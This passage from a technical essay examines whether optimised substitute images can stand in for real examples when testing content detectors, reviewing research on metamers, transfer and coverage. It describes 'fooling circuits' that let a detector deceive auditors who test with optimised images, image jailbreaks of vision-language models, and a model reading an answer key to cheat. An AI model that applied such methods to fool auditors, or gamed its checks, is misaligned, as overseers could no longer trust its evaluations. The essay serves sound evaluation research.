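Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) come closer to the tester's situation in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, because they maximised a network's output for a category instead of matching a particular picture. They used an image generator to search for such images and showed them to 25 people, who chose among 12 categories. When the network had been trained to resist small changes designed to fool it, people recognised the optimised images about as well as natural photographs. People did relatively poorly on images optimised for an ordinary network, even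 though the same generator produced them.

The researchers then looked for images that differed as much as possible from a starting picture while keeping the category output close to its original level. For the hardened network, the images became less recognisable when the researchers looked for differences in deeper layers. A tester who wants a varied collection and finds one recognisable eruption therefore can't assume that other pictures with similar scores will also be recognisable.

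Another approach is to optimise one image against several networks. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) switched between networks every few steps, reasoning that features useful to only one network would drop out, leaving those that the recognition task requires. Other networks recognised about 42 per cent of the resulting late-stage metamers on average, compared with less than 20 per cent in most of the team's earlier experiments.

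The method worked well for groups of convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. It worked less well for transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. A group of hardened transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks often failed to recognise, so here too realism and recognisability did not always go together. The recognition scores come only from networks, not human volunteers, and networks may share mistakes that people do not make.

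### Confident models and disagreeing people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images on which models and people might disagree. They paired four classifiers, all trained to resist small image changes meant to fool them, in every combination. For each pair, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classifiers would place in different categories, such as golden retriever and garbage truck. This produced 1,008 pictures. In the examples shown in the paper, the classifiers gave their target categories a mean probability of 0.99, counting only the two target categories.

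Sixty people then chose between the same two categories, with ten people judging each picture. The classifiers agreed with individual people only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50 per cent even for pictures on which all ten people gave the same answer.

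The average of 50 per cent follows from the design, because there were only two possible answers and the two classifiers being compared always gave different ones, so each person had to agree with exactly one. But a single classifier could still have been right most of the time. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case and found that a classifier that matched human judgement would have scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent. None of the four came close, so each was confidently wrong on about half of the pictures made to test it.

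These pictures are extreme cases because the search was designed to find conflict. An ordinary search for one category will probably produce fewer misleading images, as the results of Tausani and colleagues suggest. But a confident label could still be wrong even though all the pictures contained object-like shapes and the classifiers had the kind of training that usually makes optimised images more recognisable.

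An independent classifier is a better check than the one used in the search, but it cannot replace a person. On the same pictures, 17 classifiers not used to make them agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

Safety systems can make the same kind of mistake. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that changes people do not notice can make multimodal guard models, which screen pictures and text sent to an AI system, flag safe images as unsafe. So when a detector flags an optimised picture, the tester still has to check whether the picture shows anything the detector should catch.

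### The recognisability dilemma

A detector's response to a substitute is weak evidence about real content if nobody can recognise the category in the substitute. A recognisable substitute gives a much more informative result, but when the category is prohibited material, the picture may itself be prohibited.

Making the picture barely recognisable does not help much, because people will disagree about its label and it may still be illegal. Making it recognisable but unlike a photograph may not avoid the legal problem either, since some countries, including Britain, also ban certain drawings and computer-made images that are clearly not photographs. A drawing would also be poor evidence of how a detector responds to photographs.

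The tester also can't know in advance whether a search will produce prohibited material. Some of Kazemi and colleagues' innocuous phrases led to images flagged as explicit, so this may happen even when nobody intends it. Someone would have to look at the result to find out, and looking may be unlawful too. Using another model to check the result brings back the problem of confident mistakes.

Organisations with special legal permission are in a better position, although the permission might not cover everything they need. Reporting hotlines, for example, are not allowed to generate abuse material, so they could not lawfully make recognisable substitutes. They also have less need for substitutes, because they can test a detector on the real examples they hold.

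The dilemma is weaker for dangerous content that is legal to depict. Pictures of a pistol, an open wound or a drum of toxic chemicals are legal to make in most places, so the tester can look at each substitute and keep only those that recognisably show the category. Some of these pictures may still distress the people who check them.

The harm in dangerous instructions comes from the details. A page that looks like a weapon recipe but contains nonsense is recognisable and fairly safe to store. It is a good test example for a detector meant to catch anything that looks like such a recipe. For a detector meant to catch only instructions that would work, the page has the wrong label, and only an expert could tell it from a page with the right one. A page with the right label would be as dangerous as the real thing, just as a correctly labelled example of illegal material would itself be illegal.

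The dilemma disappears when a category is lawful and harmless to depict, as eruptions are outside the imaginary country. But the tester can then usually collect photographs, and so has little reason to use optimised substitutes. The main exception is lawful content that is too new or too rare to collect. A tester can ask people whether a substitute shows such content, but has few natural examples to compare it with.

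## Whether the model processes substitutes as it processes natural examples

A substitute can plainly show an eruption and still be a poor test, because a network can reach the same score in more than one way. Suppose the volcano company's model adds the outputs of two units to get its eruption score. One unit responds to ash plumes, and the other responds to a fine texture common in photographs of volcanic rock. A real photograph might score 6 by getting 5 from the plume unit and 1 from the texture unit. An optimised picture with a faint but recognisable plume and a lot of the texture might also score 6, but with 1 from the plume unit and 5 from the texture unit.

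Now suppose the engineers compress the model and accidentally disable the plume unit. The photograph's score falls to 1 and the substitute's to 5. If the detector fires at 4, it now misses the photograph but still catches the substitute, so a tester who relies on the substitute wrongly concludes that the compression did no harm. The tester can also report a fault that real photographs would not trigger. If the upload system blurs fine textures, for example, the substitute's score might fall to 1 while the photograph still scores 5.

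### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared how Inception-V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, processes optimised images and photographs. They made images that maximise units in the network's last layer, using the method in *Feature Visualization*. Each of these units stands for one category, so the researchers knew what every optimised image was supposed to represent.

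They ran the optimised images and ordinary photographs through the network and compared the activations at each layer using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure ranks the layer's units from least to most active for each of two inputs, then calculates how closely the two rankings agree. Even unrelated photographs may share features such as a blue sky, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore set two reference points. A value of 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an airplane. Writing ρ for a raw correlation, the scaled similarity is

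(ρ(optimised, natural) − ρ(different categories)) / (ρ(same category) − ρ(different categories))

To take invented numbers, suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat and an airplane at 0.30, and an optimised cat image and a cat photograph at 0.32. The scaled similarity is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

The scaled similarity stayed close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, which means that the activations for an optimised cat image resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for a pizza photograph would. Similarity rose in the last third. Using cosine similarity or Pearson correlation instead gave the same results.

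Some difference in the early layers would be acceptable, because they respond to simple features such as edges, and a drawing of a cat also has different edges from a photograph. But the similarity stayed low in later layers that researchers describe as responding to parts of objects. The rise in similarity near the last layer is weaker evidence of similar processing than it appears, because the inputs were optimised to activate a unit in that layer. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers may still come from different paths through the network.

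For the volcano company, the result matters most if the detector is a probe on a middle layer. A substitute optimised at the last layer might produce middle-layer activations that are no more similar to an eruption photograph's than an unrelated photograph's are. If the probe then misses the substitute, the tester has learned little about whether it would detect real photographs of eruptions. A probe near the output should be less affected.

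Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. Failing it is evidence that a method is untrustworthy, but passing it does not guarantee that the method is trustworthy. One reason is that the correlation covers all the units in a layer. If only the plume and texture units differed and thousands of others agreed, the similarity would be close to 1, but the compressed detector would still miss the photograph.

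The comparison covers one older network and one way of making images. Nobody appears to have published the same layer-by-layer check for a vision transformer or a language model that accepts images. Some newer work tries to make optimised images produce natural activations in such networks. For example, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises images to match the activations of real images at several layers, instead of the usual goal of a high score.

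The method compares the optimised image with the reference images one channel at a time. A channel is a group of units that detect the same feature at different places in the image. The method sorts the channel's values for the optimised image and for the reference images, then penalises differences between values of the same rank. If the optimised image gives 1, 5 and 2 and the reference gives 0, 3 and 4, the sorted lists are (1, 2, 5) and (0, 3, 4). The search then pushes the 1 towards 0, the 2 towards 3 and the 5 towards 4. The penalty discourages images that repeat one striking pattern everywhere, because they have too many high values.

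People found VITAL's images easier to understand than those from earlier methods, and the technique worked on vision transformers as well as older designs. However, sorting discards the positions of the values, so the right features could still appear in the wrong places. The method also needs real reference images. To visualise a category, Görgün and colleagues draw a random selection of photographs from it, which the volcano company cannot do.

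### Networks built to treat optimised images differently

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a network can process optimised images very differently from natural ones. They added a small "fooling circuit" to a network, which left its answers on photographs almost unchanged but completely changed the images an optimiser produced from it.

The circuit uses six units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts, and both already exist in the network. Unit E is a small classifier that the researchers trained to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for an optimised one. Units B and C pass on the donut and feather signals, and E decides which of them gets through. Unit A adds the two. The circuit amounts to

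A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where *k* is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so subtracting *k* pushes the donut term below zero and A equals F. A now behaves like an ordinary feather unit. During a search, E is 0, so the feather term disappears and A equals D. An engineer who optimises an image for this apparent feather unit will get a donut.

The researchers gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 its own circuit. A classifier distinguished photographs from optimised images with 99.49 per cent accuracy on images it had not seen in training. Its occasional mistakes reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart because a search that begins with noise produces images that look unlike photographs at every step.

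Another version needed no classifier. The researchers gave a network called ResNet-50 extra units that stay inactive unless the activation exceeds anything that natural images produce. Searches for optimised images usually go well past that level, so they trigger the extra units. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical optimised images, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. A tester could avoid this version by stopping the search at a natural level of activation, but without natural examples of the category, the tester would have to guess that level.

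The researchers doubt that such manipulation is often plausible, and present it mainly as proof that it is possible. But it would matter to an outside auditor, because a supplier who knew that the auditor would test with optimised pictures could build a detector that recognises such pictures and flags them all, regardless of how it handles real ones.

### Why the highest-scoring input says little about the rest

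Maximising a score finds an input at or near the function's peak. Geirhos and colleagues asked what someone who knows the highest and lowest points of a function, and its values there, can predict about its value anywhere else. A person who always guesses the midpoint will be wrong by at most half the range. They proved that for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes cannot guarantee anything better. For any rule that turns the extremes into predictions, and any function *f*, another function *f′* has the same extremes as *f* but makes the rule wrong somewhere by at least

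(f′max − f′min) / 2

The result still holds if the network was trained normally, or if the function can only rise as its inputs rise. A companion theorem shows that knowing the extremes does not even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the function's value at a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two very simple detectors illustrate the problem. Suppose that glow and ash each range from 0 to 1:

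Detector P: (2 × glow + ash) / 3

Detector Q: (glow + 2 × ash) / 3

Detectors P and Q both reach their maximum of 1 when glow and ash are both 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so searches for the extremes produce identical results. A daylight eruption with glow 0 and ash 1 scores 0.33 on P and 0.67 on Q, so with a threshold of 0.5, only Q detects it. A tester who had only the optimised inputs could not tell which detector the company was using.

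The theorems are about guarantees, so they do not show that real detectors usually behave as badly as the worst case. A tester who knows that the score changes only slowly as the input changes can use the extremes to tell whether a new input's score is nearer the top or the bottom. Image classifiers often lack this property, since changes too small for a person to see can reverse their answers. The tester can also add inputs with intermediate scores, which the theorems do not cover. In the example above, a single picture at (0, 1) would distinguish the detectors, but the tester would need to know to make it.

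### How well people can predict a unit's response

Optimised images from ordinary networks still contain useful information. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much these images help people predict what will activate part of a network. They too used Inception-V1, but studied its intermediate layers instead of its final categories.

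In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated one part of the network very strongly or very weakly, then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate that part strongly. Some trials used optimised reference images and others used photographs. One experiment had 10 participants and another had 23.

Participants in the smaller experiment chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images as references and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With photographs, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In the larger experiment, participants who saw only one strongly activating image in each trial scored 65 per cent with an optimised image and 73 per cent with a photograph. Experts did no better than people without experience of such networks.

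The 82 per cent result is good evidence that optimised images in an unmanipulated network are related to its normal behaviour. In a network with a fooling circuit, an optimised image of a donut would not help anyone predict a unit's response to feathers. But the test was fairly easy, because the researchers chose the new photographs from those that activated the unit most and least. Borowski and colleagues also repeat a common criticism, that an image optimised for the strongest response may leave out features that produce a weaker one, such as 70 per cent of the maximum. The network's response to ordinary eruption photographs could easily depend on such features.

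These results are compatible with the low similarity that Geirhos and colleagues found. An optimised image can show a person that a unit responds to curved, furry shapes even if the image activates many other units unnaturally. Those other units also matter to a tester, because the detector may use their activations.

### Dormant pathways

Someone has to build a fooling circuit, but a network might also contain unused routes by accident. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a route can mislead researchers who alter a model's activations. An alteration can change the model's output as if a particular feature had changed, even though it works through a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model does not normally use.

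Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common ways of altering activations push them outside their natural range. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. To show when it is not, they constructed a circuit small enough to work through by hand. It receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

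Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5

Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each unit replaces a negative result with zero. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and any positive score means "category A". Natural examples of A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Natural examples of the other category, B, are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average of A minus the average of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the B examples should turn them into A.

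| Representation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted examples count as A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural example. The shift set that example's fourth number to −0.5, a value that never occurs naturally. If engineers damaged units 1 and 2, this example would still pass, while every natural example of A would fail.

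A dormant pathway can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third category, C, and a number representing context to the circuit. When that number is small, the shifted example still counts as A. When it is above 0.75, the example counts as C, even though a context value below 1 would not naturally produce C. Similarly, a substitute at the volcano company might behave like a real eruption when a user uploads it alone, but differently when a question accompanies it.

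Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily an optimiser uses such pathways in real language models. They planted extra pathways in four models, from the small GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. The pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models' answers did not change. They then used gradient descent to find directions in the activations that would change an answer, for example from "he" to "she" after a sentence about a king. To tell which successes depended on the planted pathways, they switched those pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back.

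In the three main designs, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful changes on the pronoun task came mostly from planted pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. An optimiser will evidently use an artificial pathway if it is easier to use than the natural one.

On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far altered activations lie from natural ones did worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from those that used the planted pathways, because the genuine ones tended to lie further away. Liu and Chen had more success with a test on units later in the network. They recorded each unit's range in natural runs that gave the same answer, reran the altered case with every unit held within its range, and measured how much of the evidence for the answer disappeared.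 The test worked well when individual units left their natural ranges, but it was much less reliable, and sometimes worse than guessing, when only the combination of values was unnatural.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent. A tester making substitutes could try a similar penalty, but it would require natural activations for the target category, which the volcano company has only for text.

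Most of these pathways were artificial, and Liu and Chen found little sign of them in unmodified models. With standard methods, at most 0.8 per cent of successful changes relied on later units leaving their natural ranges. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious directions. About 30 per cent of its successes on the verb task looked suspicious, but Liu and Chen could not confirm the cause without a planted pathway. The low figures also do not rule out unnatural combinations, because the same check detected at most 2.6 per cent of the successes that used planted pathways of that kind.

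These experiments changed activations directly, whereas a substitute has to produce its activations from pixels. That restricts the search, since no real input can produce certain internal states. The risk remains, because a search over pixels also makes whichever changes raise the score fastest.

### Images optimised for a model's preferences

The most favourable recent evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues, which studies whether AI models behave as though some experiences are good or bad for them. The researchers optimised images of 256 by 256 pixels to make a model prefer them as strongly as possible. The images look like noise to people, but the models described them as showing kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman holding a baby.

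The search used only one signal, the model's choice between two options, which Ren describes as "what do you prefer, A or B" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*). Yet the images also raised the models' reports of their own wellbeing, from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper. The models also replied more positively and were less likely to end a conversation, and their performance on standard tests of ability did not fall.

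This agreement is evidence that the search did more than find pixels that make a model answer "A". Those pixels alone would give no reason to expect more cheerful replies or a model that continues a conversation. The researchers conclude that the different measures reflect something in common. Similarly, a substitute that sets off an eruption probe would be more convincing if it also led the model to describe a volcano and answer questions about ash.

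But all these measures come after the model has processed the image. If unnatural activity in an early layer creates a strong representation of kittens, every later measure may reflect that representation. Agreement between the measures then shows that the representation has broad effects, but not that the model formed it as it would from a photograph.

*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a forum post about changing such states, argues that one measure is not enough and that several should move together. It warns that even agreement between measures can mislead. For example, an intervention could improve a model's mood on every measure by making it unable to tell that it is failing a task. The philosopher Jeff Sebo also told Gioino that it remains unclear whether models express actual feelings or play a character. A tester who only wants to know whether the images act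 like natural ones does not need to answer that question.

A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety shows the preference scores of natural and optimised inputs together. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* also describes a test in which models chose repeatedly among four options, each leading to a different collection of images. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the optimised images 61 to 82 per cent of the time, although another option led to natural images that they rated highly. This shows that the models found the optimised images more attractive, but not that they process both kinds of image in the same way.

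To test whether a model processes optimised images as it processes natural ones, researchers could compare images of both kinds with equal preference scores. In one model, the optimised image overtook the best natural image after about 75 of the 500 steps, so researchers could stop the optimisation there. If the two images had the same score but different effects on self-reports or on the choice to end a conversation, the model would be processing them differently despite the equal scores. If the effects matched, the layer-by-layer comparison from Geirhos and colleagues could show whether activations in earlier layers also matched.

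Experiments that alter a model's activations suggest why substitutes should be compared with natural examples. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on an internal direction associated with pain. When researchers pushed activations along this direction, models that had chosen harmful options in 0 to 4 per cent of trials did so in 25 to 75 per cent. Ordinary text that raised activity along the same direction never produced the harmful choice. However, the text raised that activity less than the intervention did, so part of the gap may be due to strength rather than a different mechanism.

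Natural causes can still change behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers without altering its activations. Several signs of frustration increased, and the rate at which the model broke the rules by reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points.

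## Whether a substitute made on one model works on another

Testers often cannot optimise a picture against the model they want to test, because its developer keeps the weights secret. They can instead optimise it on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and upload it to the closed system. Even a company with full access to its own model will want to reuse old test pictures on each new version, since making and checking thousands of them takes time. In both cases, the picture is made on a source model and then given to a different, tested model. Researchers say the picture transfers if it has the same effect on both.

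Most research on transfer comes from computer security, where the optimised input is an attack. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) notes that small changes that fool one image classifier often fool others, and finds that the boundaries between categories lie in nearly the same places in different classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that such transfer is normal for changes to an input, but that changes to a model's internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

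### Changing the input and changing the representation

The argument starts with two networks that give every input the same score but store their information differently. Write φ(x) for the first network's representation of an input *x*, and *w* for the weights that turn it into a score, w · φ(x). The second network stores a rotated version of the same list, Q⁻¹φ(x), where *Q* is a rotation, and its weights are Qᵀw. The rotations cancel:

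(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Any change to the picture therefore affects both scores equally. Now suppose an engineer leaves the picture alone and adds a change δ to the stored numbers. The first score rises by w · δ, but the second rises by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The two effects are equal only if

w · (Qδ) = w · δ

so the rotation has to preserve whatever part of δ contributes to the score.

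This is easy to check with two numbers. The first network below stores glow and ash, and the second stores ash and the negative of glow.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | (glow, ash) | (ash, −glow) |
| Weights | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Score for a photograph with glow 1 and ash 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Score after raising the photograph's glow to 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Score for the original photograph after adding (2, 1) to the stored numbers | 8 | 3 |

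Adding (2, 1) is the most effective change of its size in the first network, but it has no effect on the second network's score.

Larger models store thousands of numbers. If *Q* is a random rotation and δ points in the most effective direction for the first network, the fraction of the effect that transfers is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

R is the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one. With *H* stored numbers, R averages zero, and its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)). For 4,096 numbers that is 0.012, so typically only about 1.2 per cent of the effect transfers, and it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The chance that 10 per cent or more transfers, in either direction, is less than one in 300 million.

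Two real networks differ by more than a random rotation, so the 1.2 per cent figure does not predict how they will behave. But experiments on real networks show the same pattern. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that changes to representations failed to transfer between image classifiers and between language models. Aligning the models' representations made the changes transfer.

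The volcano company therefore cannot use an eruption direction from an open model as a probe on its own model without correcting for the rotation between the two. It could estimate that rotation by running the same ordinary photographs through both models, but an outside tester would need access to the closed model's activations to do the same.

A picture can be given to the second network without any such translation. If its representation in the first network matches a target Φ₀, its representation in the second is Q⁻¹Φ₀, which is the second network's representation of the same target. An optimised substitute is still an ordinary input, even if the search aimed at a representation, so in this idealised case it would transfer perfectly.

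### How far real classifiers agree

Substitutes transfer perfectly between two networks only if both networks give the same score to every input, including the strange ones that a search produces. Real networks can give the same scores to nearly all photographs and still score these strange inputs differently.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, tested this with pairs of small image classifiers. The two networks in each pair had the same design and the same ten categories, but started training from different random weights. They made metamers of real images for one network and checked how often both networks gave a metamer the same label. Some of the networks were hardened against small adversarial changes to the images.

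| Source network | Tested network | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 34.7% and 52.1% (one figure for each direction) |
| Hardened | Hardened | 89.1% and 90.1% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 55.5% |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 14.0% |

Two ordinary networks trained almost identically disagreed on about half of the optimised images or more. Images from an ordinary network transferred to one hardened against attack hardly more often than chance. A tester who can choose the source model should probably choose a hardened one, which also tends to produce more recognisable pictures. But the method of hardening matters too. Nanda and colleagues compared three methods that gave similar resistance to attack, and most pairings of networks hardened by different methods were much less consistent than two networks hardened by the same method.

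Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of similarity, did not reveal this. It checks whether two networks treat the same inputs as alike, and the two ordinary networks scored 0.967 out of 1. CKA uses the networks' responses to existing images, so it does not measure how they respond to images that a search might produce. It also ignores rotations, so the two networks in the derivation would score exactly 1, even though a change to one network's representation would have almost no effect in the other.

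Larger networks show a similar pattern. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary network but did better with those from hardened networks. Metamers from an ordinary speech network transferred somewhat better than those from a comparable image network. The researchers suggest this is because all their speech networks begin with the same fixed model of the inner ear. If so, audio substitutes may transfer better between systems that process sound in the same way before it reaches the network.

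The choice of source model has a measurable effect even among ordinary networks. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 image networks from 15 design families to predict people's brain responses to photographs. They then optimised 9,000 images, each to preserve one family's predictions for a particular photograph. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated images, the error was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 in other families. The error within the family is low partly because the images were optimised on those same networks. The error in other families is still well below 1, so a good deal carried over, but this result is for predicted responses in two visual areas of the brain, not for recognising categories.

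Transfer between two families was often better in one direction than the other. About nine-tenths of this imbalance came from general tendencies of each family, not from particular pairings. A tester could therefore use harmless pictures to learn which open models make good sources, and the findings would probably be useful for other tested models too.

Some optimised pictures transfer very well. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) slightly altered photographs so that their representation at one layer moved towards that of a photograph from another category. A different classifier then chose the intended category about 32 percentage points more often than it did for pictures made with the best method that optimised the source model's output. Transfer depended heavily on the layer used, but the pattern across layers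 was similar for the different models tested. In the paper's example, both classifiers label an altered picture of a dog as an airplane. A person would still see a dog, so successful transfer does not show that a picture has the right label.

### Images in vision-language models

The volcano company's assistant is a language model that accepts images, not a classifier. Many such vision-language models have three parts. A vision network turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

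Optimised images transfer poorly between vision-language models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied images meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Across more than 40 models, the images always worked on the models used to optimise them but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision network or language model. Optimising against eight models at once did not improve transfer, although a similar approach had made metamers more recognisable to other classifiers.

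One explanation is that the search has too much freedom. There are roughly 10 to the power of two million possible images of the size that Schaeffer and colleagues used, compared with about 10 to the power of 100 possible short texts in related work. Finding an image that worked on eight models took no more steps than finding one that worked on a single model, so the search could succeed without finding anything that a ninth model would share. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that an image optimised without constraints overfitted to its source model.

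*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes the failure of images to transfer to the connector. Text enters these models as a sequence of units from a fixed vocabulary, but each model's connector converts images in its own way, so the same change to a picture can push two language models' representations in unrelated directions. On this view, an optimised image acts much like a direct change to the activations. Schaeffer and colleagues found some support for this when images failed to transfer between two initially identical models whose connectors were trained on different schedules.

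The comparison has limits, because ordinary photographs pass through the same connectors and different models still recognise them. Training pushes every connector to pass on the visible content of photographs, but does little to make two connectors treat an arbitrary pattern of pixels alike, so the argument applies best to substitutes that look like noise. A picture that plainly shows an eruption should transfer much better. The images in these experiments were also meant to change a model's behaviour, not to show it an example of a category, so their failure to transfer is only indirect evidence about substitutes.

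Closely related models are an exception. Schaeffer and colleagues saw partial transfer between models that started identical and differed only in some extra training data. More generally, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that transfer was more common between language models with similar representations, and increased when researchers made the representations more similar.

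A tester may not be able to reuse an optimised image even on a later version of the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on a model after one pass through its training data, and the image raised the model's score for unwanted answers from about 30 per cent to 87.5 per cent. After the model had made two more passes through the same data, the image produced a score of only about 40 per cent, so roughly a sixth of the effect remained. The problem may be smaller with mature models. Nanda and colleagues trained a classifier on growing amounts of data and found that successive versions became more consistent with each other, until the improvement levelled off.

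If the volcano company's detector flags 90 per cent of its old substitutes before an update and 50 per cent afterwards, the detector may have become worse, or the update may have changed only how it responds to unnatural patterns, so that it still catches real photographs as well as before.

### What a failed transfer means

The same uncertainty arises when a tester uses pictures optimised on an open model to test a closed detector. Suppose the open model registers an eruption in all 100 substitutes and the closed detector flags 40. The detector has missed 60 per cent of the eruptions if every picture shows one, but it has made no mistakes if only those 40 do. The open model's responses can't show which is true, because the search optimised the pictures to produce those responses.

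Looking at the pictures is the most helpful way to judge whether a substitute will work on another model. Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognised a network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognised them. Most other models will therefore probably fail to recognise a substitute that looks like static to people, and if the tested detector misses it, that is little evidence about whether the detector would miss real eruptions. If people clearly see an eruption in the substitute, the miss is a real error. When the material is prohibited, though, testers may not be allowed to look at it.

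Models that were not used in the search can provide weaker evidence, since they may make the same mistake, as with the dog that two classifiers label as an airplane. The tester can also ask the tested model to describe the picture. If it describes a volcano but the probe does not respond, the model has recognised the category and the probe has missed it. If it describes coloured noise, the picture may not work as an example of the category for that model.

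How the tester found the failures also matters. Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the source network represented much like a real image but a second network represented as differently as possible. The second network's representations of the real and optimised images had a similarity of less than 0.1 out of 1, even when both networks were hardened. A tester with access to both models could therefore produce almost any number of pictures that one detects and the other misses. That number would mostly reflect how long the tester searched, not how often the detector misses real eruptions.

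If the two models have different designs and training data, a successful transfer is better evidence that the picture contains something both associate with eruptions. If the company built its assistant from the same open model that the tester used, both may simply respond to the same meaningless texture.

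## How much of a category the substitutes cover

Every substitute in a test set can be a recognisable eruption that works on the tested model, and the set can still contain only a few kinds of eruption picture. Real eruption pictures differ in subtype (an ash column or a lava flow), style (a news photograph or a film still), recording conditions (light, blur, compression) and context (a holiday album or a captioned joke). Coverage is the share of this variety that a test set includes.

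Suppose real eruption uploads fall into five kinds, with the invented shares and detector recall below. The last column gives the recall a tester would measure if the substitutes covered that kind and all the kinds above it, in their natural proportions, and were as hard to detect as real pictures of the same kind.

| Kind of picture | Share of real uploads | Recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
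| Ash columns in daylight | 40% | 99% | 99.0% |
| Lava at night | 25% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Distant eruptions in haze | 20% | 80% | 93.4% |
| Blurred shots from a moving car | 10% | 50% | 88.8% |
| Photographs of a screen showing an eruption | 5% | 20% | 85.4% |

Substitutes that reach only the first two kinds suggest a recall of about 97 per cent:

(0.40 × 99% + 0.25 × 95%) / 0.65 = 97.5%

The true recall is about 85 per cent, so the detector misses nearly six times as many eruptions as the test suggests. The substitutes cover only two of the five kinds, but those two make up 65 per cent of real uploads. A tester who knew that share could at least calculate limits on the true recall. The two covered kinds contribute about 63 percentage points, and the other three could add between 0 and 35, so the true recall lies between 63 and 98 per cent.

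A test set with equal numbers of all five kinds would give a measured recall of 68.8 per cent, which is far too low because the rare, difficult kinds would count as much as the common ones.

### Why searches return to the same patterns

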